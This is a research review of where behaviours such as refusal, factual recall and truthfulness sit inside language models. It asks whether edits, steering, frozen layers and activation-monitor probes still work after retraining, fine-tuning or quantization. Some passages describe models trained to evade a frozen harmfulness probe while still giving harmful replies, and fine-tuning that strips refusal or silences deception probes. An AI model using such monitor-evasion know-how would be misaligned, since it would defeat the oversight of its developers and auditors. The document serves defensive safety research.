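| Seed 777 | 8.7, 9.0 | 95.6% | 29.0% |

No two models have the same set of heads, but this is weak evidence that they differ, because head numbers are arbitrary. Swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. Layer numbers are not arbitrary, and the same ones recur across models. All five Stanford models need a head in layer 8, and four of them also need one in layer 10. If each model's two heads came from two random layers, all five would share a layer about 0.15 per cent of the time. Even if the heads had to be in the top six layers, the chance would be about 2.5 per cent.

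OpenAI's model also uses layer 8, but it needs three heads, and its best pair succeeds only 46.6 per cent of the time. This difference may not come from the seed, because the Stanford models also had a different training recipe and scale attention differently.

The number of heads is less stable than the layers, and a claim that "two heads do this" depends partly on the success-rate threshold. With a threshold of 95 per cent instead of 90, two of the five Stanford models need a third head. For seed 21, the number needed at 95 per cent went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, although the best pair's success rate stayed between 93.7 and 96.3 per cent.

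### Why the middle layers look unstable

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared heads without choosing a task. They trained 26 small architectures, with 2 to 12 layers and 7 to 124 million parameters, 50 times each with different seeds, or five times for the 12-layer models. They matched each head to the head with the most similar pattern of attention weights in the same layer of every other run. The stability score is the average cosine similarity of these matches.

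In one 8-layer model, the average score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. Across the 8- and 12-layer architectures, the least stable layer was at a relative depth of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. When Bali and colleagues let heads match with heads in any layer, most of the best matches were still at the same depth, though matches in neighbouring layers were more common in the middle of the network.

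The dip in the middle layers may partly reflect how varied the heads there are. Bali and colleagues found that heads in these layers were also the least similar to other heads in their own layer. If all the heads in layer 1 have nearly the same pattern, each will find a close match in any other run, whether or not training gave it a stable role. A head with a distinctive pattern can score high only if the other run produced that pattern too.

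The scores also depend on how the model was trained. Replacing the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which shrinks weights slightly at each step, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and barely changed the quality of the models' predictions. Developers have used AdamW to train many large models, including Llama, so the results with Adam may overstate how unstable heads are in those models.

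Bali and colleagues report that the running sum is more stable than the heads that write to it. That is plausible, but they used a different similarity measure for the running sum, which ignores rotations of the activation space, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those for the heads.

### When a head forms, and where

Pythia, a suite of models from EleutherAI, includes nine pretraining seeds for each of its smaller sizes, with checkpoints saved throughout training. Trott used four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, to study heads that attend to the previous token. In every size, these heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The larger models formed these heads slightly earlier, and their heads ended up attending more strongly to the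 previous token.

Their position varied more. In the six-layer Pythia-14M, the strongest of these heads tended to be in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same split for heads that help the model interpret ambiguous words, for example by attending from "lamb" to "marinated". The head that did this most strongly was in layer 3 in about half of the nine seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. In both groups, attention changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000.

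Both seed comparisons measured where heads attend, not whether the behaviour depends on those heads. Trott's findings about position also changed under a different definition of a previous-token head, though the findings about timing did not.

A move of one layer in a six-layer model is 17 per cent of its depth, which would correspond to about five layers in a 32-layer model. Nobody knows whether the effect of a seed grows with depth in this way or stays at about one layer. This matters for every comparison between model families, because families also differ in their seeds. For example, the best ranges for factual recall in the base versions of OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are six layers apart. Until someone measures how far a new seed moves the range, we can't attribute that gap to the architecture or the training data.

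Agreement between families is easier to interpret, because it means the location survived a new seed along with everything else that changed. Park and Jo found the early MLP site for facts even in LLaDA-8B, which was trained with a different objective. It would be surprising if that site disappeared when only the seed changed.

### Over the course of training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. They used four simple tasks, including the one with Mary and John. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

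Tigges and colleagues found that models with 160 million parameters or more solve the name task in three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to direct attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. Each step generally explained more than 50 per cent of the relevant effect, and the last step more than 70 per cent. These percentages stayed stable once the circuit had formed. The smallest of these models lacked one type of head that the larger ones used, but the overall process was the same.

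The particular heads did change. In Pythia-160M, a head in layer 4 began copying names after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion. Another head, in layer 5, promoted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", but lost this role towards the end of training as a head in layer 11 took on more of it. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, so the role moved half the depth of the network while performance on the related task held up. A claim about a layer can therefore stop being true during pretraining, even without a new seed.

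Circuits in larger models had more components but generally changed less from one checkpoint to the next. But the four tasks are simple enough for small models to perform, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

Larger models may also depend less on their seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models with different seeds assign to the next token. These probabilities diverged early in training, then slowly became more similar again in larger models but not in smaller ones. Experiments on small models may therefore overstate how much the seed matters in large ones. However, predictions of rare words and content words converged less reliably than those of common words, and facts often involve rare names. Models can also make similar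 predictions with different components, as the six versions of GPT-2 Small do.

### Refusal and recall in models of different sizes

He and colleagues also searched for refusal directions in four sizes of Qwen2.5 chat models. The models refused between 65 and 91 per cent of harmful requests before the selected direction was removed, and none refused more than 1.4 per cent afterwards.

| Parameters | Source layer | Relative depth |
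|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 13 of 24 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 billion | 15 of 28 | 0.54 |
| 3 billion | 19 of 36 | 0.53 |
| 7.6 billion | 14 of 28 | 0.50 |

The layer number varies by six, but the relative depth hardly changes. Four layers picked at random would be this close in relative depth less than one time in a thousand, or less than one time in a hundred if all four came from the middle half of the network. So within Qwen2.5, relative depth is a good guide to where a search will find the direction in a model of another size.

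The pattern in Qwen2.5 doesn't hold as well in other models. The source layer was at a relative depth of 0.35 in a Granite model from IBM, and its relative depth varied widely across the three Llama-2 models that Arditi and colleagues studied. The largest of those has 70 billion parameters, so the Qwen2.5 pattern might also fail at larger sizes.

For factual recall, He and colleagues counted how many heads at the last token they had to patch to change the capital city that a model names. They needed three heads in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, two in the 1.5-billion one and three in the 3-billion one, so the number didn't grow with size. But this test measures the late stage of recall, after the early MLPs have contributed.

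At the early site, model size might explain why Choe and colleagues' knockout test favoured MLPs in Llama-3.2-1B but attention in Llama-3.2-3B. But they tested only one model of each size, so the difference could also come from the training seed or from noise in the test.

A behaviour's location can also be less distinct in a larger model. In Pythia-14M, ablating the heads that Rivière and Trott linked to ambiguous words clearly hurt the model's ability to tell meanings apart. In the fully trained Pythia-410M, the candidate heads were spread over early and late layers, and ablating the selected ones did no more damage than ablating control heads.

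Comparisons of attention heads across seeds stop at 410 million parameters, while the refusal directions come from models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Researchers have traced facts to the subject's last token in models with 124 million to 20 billion parameters, and the main tests of toxic neurons cover about 355 million to 8 billion. Small models with several public seeds could therefore be used to test whether the findings on facts, and perhaps toxicity, hold across seeds, but not the findings on refusal, which so far come only from larger models.

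### Do unstable heads threaten claims about layers?

Bali and colleagues warn that circuits found in a single model may have arisen by chance, which would make them a poor basis for safety monitoring. The least stable heads are at depths where many studies place refusal, and close to where some place factual recall. But this doesn't show that those behaviours would move if a developer retrained the model.

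Suppose two heads in layer 12 add 0.7 and 0.3 to a refusal signal in one run, and three heads in that layer add 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in another. The heads match poorly, but the layer adds 1.0 in both runs, so patching or ablating the whole layer could give the same result. The main claim about facts also concerns MLPs, which Bali and colleagues didn't compare, and the refusal direction lies in the running sum, not in any single head.

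The instability is a more serious problem for claims that name individual heads, such as the minimal set of heads for toxicity in *CausalDetox* or the twenty heads linked to sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B. The numbering of heads and neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so after retraining from a new seed, researchers would have to search again for these heads and for any listed toxic or safety neurons.

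A claim about approximate depth is more likely to survive retraining. The Stanford models reuse layer 8, and most of the best matches between heads are at the same depth, although the role that moved from layer 5 to layer 11 shows that this doesn't always hold. A direct test for facts would be to run the same causal trace on all nine seeds of Pythia-410M, using facts that all nine models recall correctly. A test for refusal would have to give several pretraining runs the same safety training and then repeat the search for a direction in each. It would also need several sampled replies per prompt, because random sampling alone changes a model's safety decision on about a quarter of prompts, according to work cited in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*.

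## Does knowing the place tell you where to intervene?

Researchers often locate a behaviour because they hope to change it there. Suppose causal tracing suggests that a model recalls who runs a company in the MLPs of layers 4 to 7. The company gets a new boss, and the developer wants to correct the answer in the next version of the model by editing those four layers. The trace justifies that choice only if four things are true:

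1. The trace found the layers on which recall depends.
2. Recall depends on the same layers in the next version.
3. Editing those layers changes the answer.
4. No other part of the model can bring the old answer back.

The argument for steering a model or freezing some of its layers has the same form. Freezing is meant to preserve a behaviour, so the last premise in the argument for freezing is that no other part of the model can undo that behaviour.

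A developer who can easily try an edit at every layer doesn't need the first two premises, because the results show at which layer the edit works. The premises matter when there are too many places to try, or when a trial can't reveal the failure the developer is worried about.

### Finding the layers, and finding them again

Nobody knows where a pretrained model stores a given fact, so it is hard to check whether a localization method has found the right place. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that comparing one method with another shows only whether the two agree. Its testbed fixes in advance which weights will store new information, so a method's results can be checked against those weights. But models may store planted information differently from what they learn in ordinary pretraining.

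A test can also find a component that does contribute to the behaviour but is the wrong place to intervene. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the MLPs that look up a fact from later components that extract the answer from the running sum. Its hypothesis is that edits are most robust at the lookup stage, because if the fact is still in the running sum, an attacker may find another way to extract it. Methods such as causal tracing score components by their effect on the output, so they may favour the extraction stage.

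Even a correct location can go out of date, as the six-layer shift in Qwen3's tracing peak suggested. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated a circuit search throughout the fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They measured how much each connection's effect had changed since the start and added up the changes. The circuits changed substantially even on tasks the models already did well, and attention changed much more than the MLPs. They conclude that a location found before training is a poor guide to which weights to train.

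Some of the movement in attention may be noise, because attention was also less consistent than the MLPs when Chen and colleagues compared circuits found from different random samples of the same data. Either way, a location in the MLPs seems safer to reuse than one in attention, which helps with editing facts.

An editing tool can also go out of date as the model changes. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained an auxiliary network to turn a requested correction into a change of weights. After ten corrections in a row, its success rate was close to zero. They think this happened because the network had learned from the original weights, and each correction moved the model further from them. A different method, built for long series of edits, still worked after 100.

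### Tracing a fact and editing it

The best-known test of the third premise is the 2023 study by Hase and colleagues. They edited facts in GPT-J with ROME, the method Meng and colleagues had developed, which changes one weight matrix in one MLP. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.91 scores 0.9. If tracing showed where to edit, edits at a layer should work best for the facts with the strongest tracing effect there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

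Hase and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in edit scores they could predict from the choice of layer and from the tracing effect.

| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The choice of layer mattered less than the first figure suggests. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, layer 28, so most of the variation explained by layer must come from the failure there. Since edits succeeded at almost every layer, there was little variation in success for tracing to predict.

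That can't be the whole explanation, because tracing predicted success hardly any better where success varied more. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Once they accounted for the choice of layer, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percentage points of the variation in editing success.

Tracing helped most in a variant called Fact Forcing, where the model receives the subject's name with the same random noise as in causal tracing and the edit has to make it give the right answer anyway. When the edit was ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, tracing explained about 3 additional points, roughly twice as much as in the other experiments. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. Fact Forcing also has little practical use, and tracing gave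 no useful guidance for the more practical task of erasing facts. *LACUNA* cites a 2025 study with a similar result for unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge.

An edit can work in a layer that doesn't seem to hold the fact, and Hase and colleagues suggest that this is because it overrides the layers that do. For example, a strong enough push towards the new answer at layer 6 could outweigh what layers 10 to 15 add. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. Hase and colleagues did not test this idea.

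This result concerns which layer to edit for a particular fact. Tracing was more useful for choosing the token, since ROME works better at the subject's last token than at other tokens.

### When averages agree

Tracing could still predict the best layers to edit for facts in general. Park and Jo tested this in their two main diffusion models by editing four neighbouring layers at a time and moving the window up through the network. The rank correlation between the average edit success in each window and the average tracing effect there was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

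The figure for Dream is low because editing still worked in higher layers, where the tracing effect had faded. A poor trace doesn't explain it, since two other localization methods agreed almost perfectly with the trace. A developer who followed the trace in Dream would therefore have made successful edits, but would have been wrong to think that editing worked only in those layers.

Park and Jo chose the layers for their other experiments by trying every window of layers in each model, because default settings from earlier work didn't carry over reliably. The best window was layers 7–10 in Qwen2.5 but 4–7 in Dream, which started from Qwen2.5's weights. It was 4–7 in both LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5, a further-trained version of LLaDA. The choice mattered little in LLaDA-1.5, where all five windows they tried succeeded on 89 to 95 per cent of facts.

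An edit can also fail when it is made at the right layers. When the new answer was four tokens long, edits succeeded 89 per cent of the time in Llama but only 27 per cent in LLaDA. LLaDA is a diffusion model, so it can fill in a long answer piece by piece in any order, but the edit was designed only for a completely blank answer. Designing it for partly filled answers as well raised success to 73 per cent at the same layers. A developer who saw only the 27 per cent figure might have looked for different layers to edit.

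The choice of layers to edit may matter more for what follows from a fact than for the fact itself. In a model that handles both images and text, Gu and colleagues compared editing the last three layers with editing the layers that causal tracing selected. Success on the edited question was almost the same, at 94.8 per cent for the last three layers and 95.2 per cent for the selected ones. Success on related questions about the same image rose from 70.9 to 75.0 per cent, and to just over 76 per cent when layers were chosen separately for each input. This is evidence for localization, but the comparison had no control that edited three randomly chosen earlier layers, so the gain could come just from avoiding the last layers.

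### What a successful edit proves

Researchers also reason in the other direction, that if editing a place changes a behaviour, the behaviour must be there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned Llama model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method used probes to pick 16 heads and steered the model by adding a direction at each. Steering at the chosen heads worked far better than steering at 16 random ones, which looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads are special.

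Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple steering directions with edits they trained to be as effective as possible. Editing the chosen heads this way made the model's answers about as truthful and informative as fine-tuning all the heads did, and editing random heads often worked just as well. The chosen heads' original advantage seems to have come from a steering method that suited heads with good probes.

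Trained edits worked even at single attention heads. Of 24 heads picked at random, five could be edited to match the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If about a fifth of random heads can control truthfulness, a successful edit at one of them is almost no evidence of where the model normally produces truthful answers.

*LoFiT* (2024) gives the best evidence on the other side. It learns a scaling factor for every attention head, uses these factors to select 3 per cent of the heads, and then trains a vector to add to each selected head's output. Across three models and three tasks, the selected heads averaged 73.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.4 per cent for random heads. Heads from the layers where a probe did best averaged about 67 per cent, so the gain depended on how the heads were chosen.

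The benefit of selecting heads also depended on the task. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, the selected heads beat random ones by 11.5 points in Llama-2-7B and 2.4 points in Llama-2-13B. Using heads selected for a different task lowered scores by up to 10 points. On questions about family relationships, however, random heads came within two points of the selected ones in all three models and did slightly better in one.

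Both studies trained their edits and used TruthfulQA, but they scored the results differently, which is one likely reason they disagree. *LoFiT* measured how often the model ranked the true answer first among several given ones, whereas Wang and Veitch mainly judged answers the model wrote itself. Wang and Veitch also used multiple-choice scores, and on those their probe-selected heads had a small advantage. The heads may therefore matter for how a model ranks given answers, but they may not be the only place to intervene to change what it writes.

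### Training only the middle layers

The choice of layers can also matter for side effects. Safety training often makes a reasoning model worse at reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tried to avoid this by applying a very small LoRA to only 16 of a DeepSeek R1-Distill model's 48 layers when training it to refuse. They compared layers 5–20, 17–32 and 25–40.

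Training only the middle block gave the best balance between safety and reasoning. On mathematics and science questions, it matched training all 48 layers, and it came close on programming. Training either of the other two blocks gave noticeably worse results. All three blocks had the same number of layers, so size can't explain the difference.

This result fits the evidence that refusal directions often work best in the middle of a network, but it comes from one model, and the blocks overlap. It also doesn't show that a localization test would have found the right layers, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman found them by training all three versions and comparing the results.

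### Choosing a layer to steer

Steering at the wrong layer can do harm. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that steering at layer 15 improved performance, steering at early layers did almost nothing, and steering at some other layers was worse than not steering at all. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) finds that the layer where a probe does best was the wrong choice for steering the emotion of replies in three models that handle text, images and sound.

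| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM | 10 | 19 |

Results from speech recognition are mixed. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) correlates probe accuracy with the benefit of steering across layers. In one test on the Whisper model, the correlation was 0.004, with probe accuracy peaking at layer 9 and the benefit of steering at layer 23. In a test on another model, HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64 and the peaks were one layer apart.

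A different score did better on language models. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by the distance between activations with and without the property, relative to their spread. Steering at the top-ranked layer achieved a median of 83 per cent of the improvement available at the best layer. Trying the top three achieved 97 per cent, with 15 test runs instead of the 110 needed for a full search. The score may do better because it can distinguish between layers that all separate the examples perfectly, whereas probe accuracy is 100 per cent for each of them. The tests used multiple-choice questions, though, so the method may work less well for free text.

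The best place to intervene may also be a group of layers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects one layer for detecting a behaviour. It uses a separate measurement to select five neighbouring layers for steering, because the effect of steering was spread across them. In *Stories in Space*, steering a range of layers worked better than steering a single layer.

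If steering at layer 15 stops working after fine-tuning, the direction may still work at another layer. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) warns that testing a single fixed layer can make steering look unreliable even when it would have a strong effect at a different layer.

### Other parts of the model can take over

The last premise fails most often. When some layers were frozen, harmful fine-tuning still removed refusal through the layers above them, and DPO reduced toxicity mostly without the best-known toxic neurons. The five interchangeable heads in Alpaca and the many editable layers in GPT-J are also evidence against this premise.

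Whether this is a problem depends on the goal. Someone who wants to correct a fact or steer a reply needs only one place that works, so having many helps. Someone who wants to erase knowledge or protect a model's refusal behaviour has to deal with all of them, because another layer may still supply a fact that was erased at one layer, and protecting one layer leaves the others open to damage.

Knowing where a behaviour is located also doesn't tell a developer what side effects an intervention there will have. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) keeps the data and the unlearning methods the same and changes only the model. Models in which different kinds of knowledge were more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain. Two models could therefore store a dangerous fact in the same layer and still differ in how much else they lose when a developer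 removes it.

### What to repeat for a new version

A 32-layer model has only 29 windows of four consecutive layers, so a developer can try them all. But there are more than 10³⁴ ways to choose 16 heads out of 1,024, so a developer who wants to intervene on particular heads or neurons needs some form of localization to narrow the choice. Since attention circuits shift during fine-tuning, the developer should repeat the localization after any substantial further training.

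| Intervention | How to choose the place | What to repeat for a new version | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting facts | Try every window of MLP layers | The search, and the fitting of any trained editor | Equally large windows elsewhere |
| Steering | Rank the layers, then try the best few | The direction, layer and strength | Random directions of the same length |
| Changing chosen heads or neurons | Localize first | The localization | As many random heads or neurons, with equally well-trained edits |
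| Erasing knowledge | Localize, then try to recover the knowledge | Both steps | The same erasing method applied elsewhere |
| Freezing layers to protect refusal | Freeze different blocks and fine-tune on harmful data | The harmful fine-tuning | The same number of layers frozen elsewhere |

For editing and steering, the old location is a sensible first guess, especially after quantization, which usually left directions almost unchanged. If that location still works on new test questions, the developer may not need to search again. Any search should use one set of questions to choose the layer and another to report the result, because the best of 29 windows will look better than it is on the questions used to choose it.

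Tests of erasing and freezing have to include the attack the change is meant to withstand, because success on ordinary prompts doesn't show that the knowledge is gone or that refusal is safe. For freezing, each combination of block and amount of harmful data needs its own training run, so trying them all quickly takes a lot of compute. A localization result can reduce the number of runs by suggesting which blocks to try first, but those blocks still have to be tested.

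## Can an audit rely on a location found in an earlier version?

Auditors and safety teams also use locations to watch a model without changing it. A common tool is an activation monitor, a classifier that reads the model's activations as it runs and raises an alarm if they suggest, say, a harmful request. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) treats a linear probe on one layer as the baseline design. The model computes the activations anyway, so reading them takes little extra compute. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog) reports that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the model's size.

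Such a monitor raises an alarm when

w · h(l) + b ≥ T

where h(l) is the activation at layer l, w is the probe's direction, b is a fixed offset and T is the alarm threshold. Its builder settles all of these on one version of the model, and after an update each can go wrong separately. The signal can fade at layer l while other layers still carry it. It can stay at layer l but turn away from w. Or all the scores can drift, so that the old threshold flags too many prompts or too few.

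An auditor with labelled prompts can tell these failures apart. If the old probe fails but a new probe at the same layer works, the direction has moved. If new probes work only at other layers, the auditor is probing the wrong layer. If the old probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones but flags a different number of prompts, the threshold is wrong.

A behaviour can persist after a monitor stops detecting it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained so that a frozen probe would not detect harmfulness. Training succeeded completely by the probe's measure, yet the harmfulness of the models' replies stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and newly fitted probes could still detect it. This is an extreme case because ordinary updates don't optimize against the monitor, but they can, as a side effect, shift activations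 away from what the monitor detects.

### Twelve kinds of update

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and tested them again after the models were quantized or fine-tuned. The four monitors were for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and what Duan calls refusal-compliance. Each probe used the activations at the prompt's last token in one of six layers, from layer 4 to layer 24. Duan trained five probes per monitor and layer, each on a different 85 per cent of the training data. With twelve kinds of update, some of them unavailable for Gemma, this gave 2,520 cases.

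Duan calls a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 a "big drop" and treats a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantization (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
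| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA (LoRA on a 4-bit model) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The quantization results fit the earlier evidence that quantization barely rotates a direction. The fine-tuning results include merged and unmerged versions of each adapter, but these should not be counted as separate evidence. Merging an adapter into the weights hardly changes what the model computes, and the two versions failed in almost exactly the same cases. The fine-tuning results therefore come from only eight training runs, four for each model. When Duan repeated the safety fine-tuning with three seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024, so a single odd run is unlikely to explain the result.

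The frequency of big drops varied as much between monitors as between updates. Big drops occurred in 57 per cent of cases for personal information, 36 per cent for harmful requests, 21 per cent for high-stakes situations and 8 per cent for refusal-compliance. These rates include the quantized models, which account for a third of the cases but only 16 of the 768 big drops. After fine-tuning alone, the rate must be between 82 and 86 per cent for personal information and between 8 and 12 per cent for refusal-compliance.

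The personal-information probes started out weaker, with a median AUROC of 0.848, and one of the LoRA adapters was trained to remove personal information from text. Duan also suggests that fine-tuning can displace a detail such as a phone number more easily than a broad distinction such as harmfulness.

The stability of the refusal-compliance probes is weak evidence that the models still refuse. Duan trained the probes to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound similar, regardless of how the model replied. The harmful fine-tuning experiments showed that a model can keep that distinction after it has stopped refusing.

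Fine-tuning weakened probes at most of the six layers, and no depth was safe from it. But when Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, they recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases checked. The signal was still in the layer but no longer matched the old direction, so by the grades used earlier, only the layer survived. Probes that read the model's reply may be more fragile than those that read the prompt, since their AUROC fell by 0.082 in 12 cases, compared with 0.030 for the prompt probes.

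### Beliefs, distillation and the angle between directions

Probes for what a model believes can also become less accurate after the model changes, though this may be because the belief itself has changed. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fine-tuned chat models on invented documents to give them new beliefs and behaviours. They used truth probes from the original models to separate real entities from fictional ones. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 in Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 in Llama-3.3-70B.

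The original probes' score also depended on how the training was applied to the chat model. They scored 0.75 when Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen's base model on the documents and added the resulting weight change to the chat model.

Some of the fall in the old probes' AUROC on Qwen may reflect a real change in the model. After direct fine-tuning, Qwen gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance of being real, up from 1 per cent. In Llama, the old probes ranked real and fictional entities almost as well as before, even though the gap between the chances the model gave the two groups of being real shrank from 86.5 to 50.3 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the AUROC would have missed most of that change.

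Probes work almost as well after other updates. Tsatsos also applied probes for unsafe prompts from the four base models described earlier, unchanged, to the chat and DeepSeek R1-Distill versions. Despite the turn of 17 to 35 degrees, the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This result conflicts less with Duan's than it seems to, because Tsatsos used XSTest, the prompt set used for Duan's most stable monitor.

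The probes lost less separation than the angle suggested. If the direction separating the two groups of prompts had only rotated, and the groups formed equal round clouds, a rotation of θ would leave the probe with cos θ of the available separation, or 82 to 86 per cent in the distilled models. The probes kept 88 to 98 per cent. An activation can move a long way at right angles to the probe's direction w without changing the probe's score, so an auditor has to test the old probe on the new version rather than infer its accuracy from a cosine.

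Evidence on reinforcement learning is thin and mixed. In *The Probe Went Silent*, the pseudonymous blogger bigsnarfdude (2026) reports second-hand that, in work by the research group FAR.AI, ordinary reinforcement learning on coding cut the AUROC of deception probes from 0.991 to 0.376, worse than guessing. But a preliminary check by Tsatsos found that activations barely changed in the available reinforcement-learning versions of the same base models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998.

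### The same ranking, fifteen times the false alarms

A monitor can become unusable after a model update even if its AUROC holds steady. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes that detect harmful prompts across 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each original model, they chose the best layer and set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts. They then ran the same prompts through the updated model without changing the probe or the threshold.

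The worst case was the update from the base Mistral-7B to its first chat version. The false-alarm rate on harmless prompts rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, though this was its largest change in either direction in any of the 18 tests (two updates were each tested on two datasets).

The monitor also caught more harmful prompts after the update, 79.1 per cent instead of 39.6. If the traffic includes 1,000 harmful prompts, the monitor catches 396 before the update, with about 26 false alarms for each one caught, and 791 afterwards, with about 191 false alarms for each. A review team that could handle the old volume of alerts would be overwhelmed.

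As with the shifted scores after harmful fine-tuning, AUROC misses this because the order of the scores hardly changes. Take five harmless and three harmful prompts, with an alarm at any score of 6 or more:

| Version | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5, 7, 8 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 0.93 |
| Every score up by 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 7, 9, 10 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 0.93 |
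| Every score down by 2 | −1, 0, 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.93 |

In all three versions, the harmful prompt scores higher in 14 of the 15 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 14/15. Only where the scores fall relative to the threshold changes.

The last row also matches a real case. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's chat model, the false-alarm rate fell by about 95 per cent, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent. The AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973. Someone who saw only the alarms might think the update was an improvement.

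If the harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share that raises an alarm is

1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. A 1 per cent rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and a 15.12 per cent rate puts it 1.03 above. An upward drift of 1.3 standard deviations would therefore be enough to produce the Mistral result. In practice the spread changes as well. In a second set of updates, Shire and Kim could account for the new false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 91 per cent of 63 cases from the mean and spread together, but in only 73 per cent from the mean alone.

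The rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, which mostly compared base models with their chat versions. In the other nine, mostly of successive chat versions and single training steps, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The later training steps of OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 changed it by no more than about 22 per cent. The difference between the two groups may come from the input format, because the first group of models received plain text and the second mostly received their own chat formats.

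The token position a probe reads also matters. From the chat version of Llama-3-8B to that of Llama-3.1-8B, the rate more than doubled for a probe that read the average over the user's message, but fell by at least half for a probe that read the last position and had its layer selected again.

By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 tests shows a stale probe. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B nine times with LoRA, and the median AUROC fell by only about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's LoRA cases. They can't explain the difference. Part of it may come from the choice of layer, since Shire and Kim report results at the layer where the original probe worked best, while Duan pools results from six fixed layers. At other layers, Shire and Kim's probes lost up to 0.106 AUROC in the public updates.

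### Three repairs and what they cost

The easiest repair is to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set the new threshold so that 1 per cent of them would raise an alarm. This needs no new labels, and in all nine tests in the first group it brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

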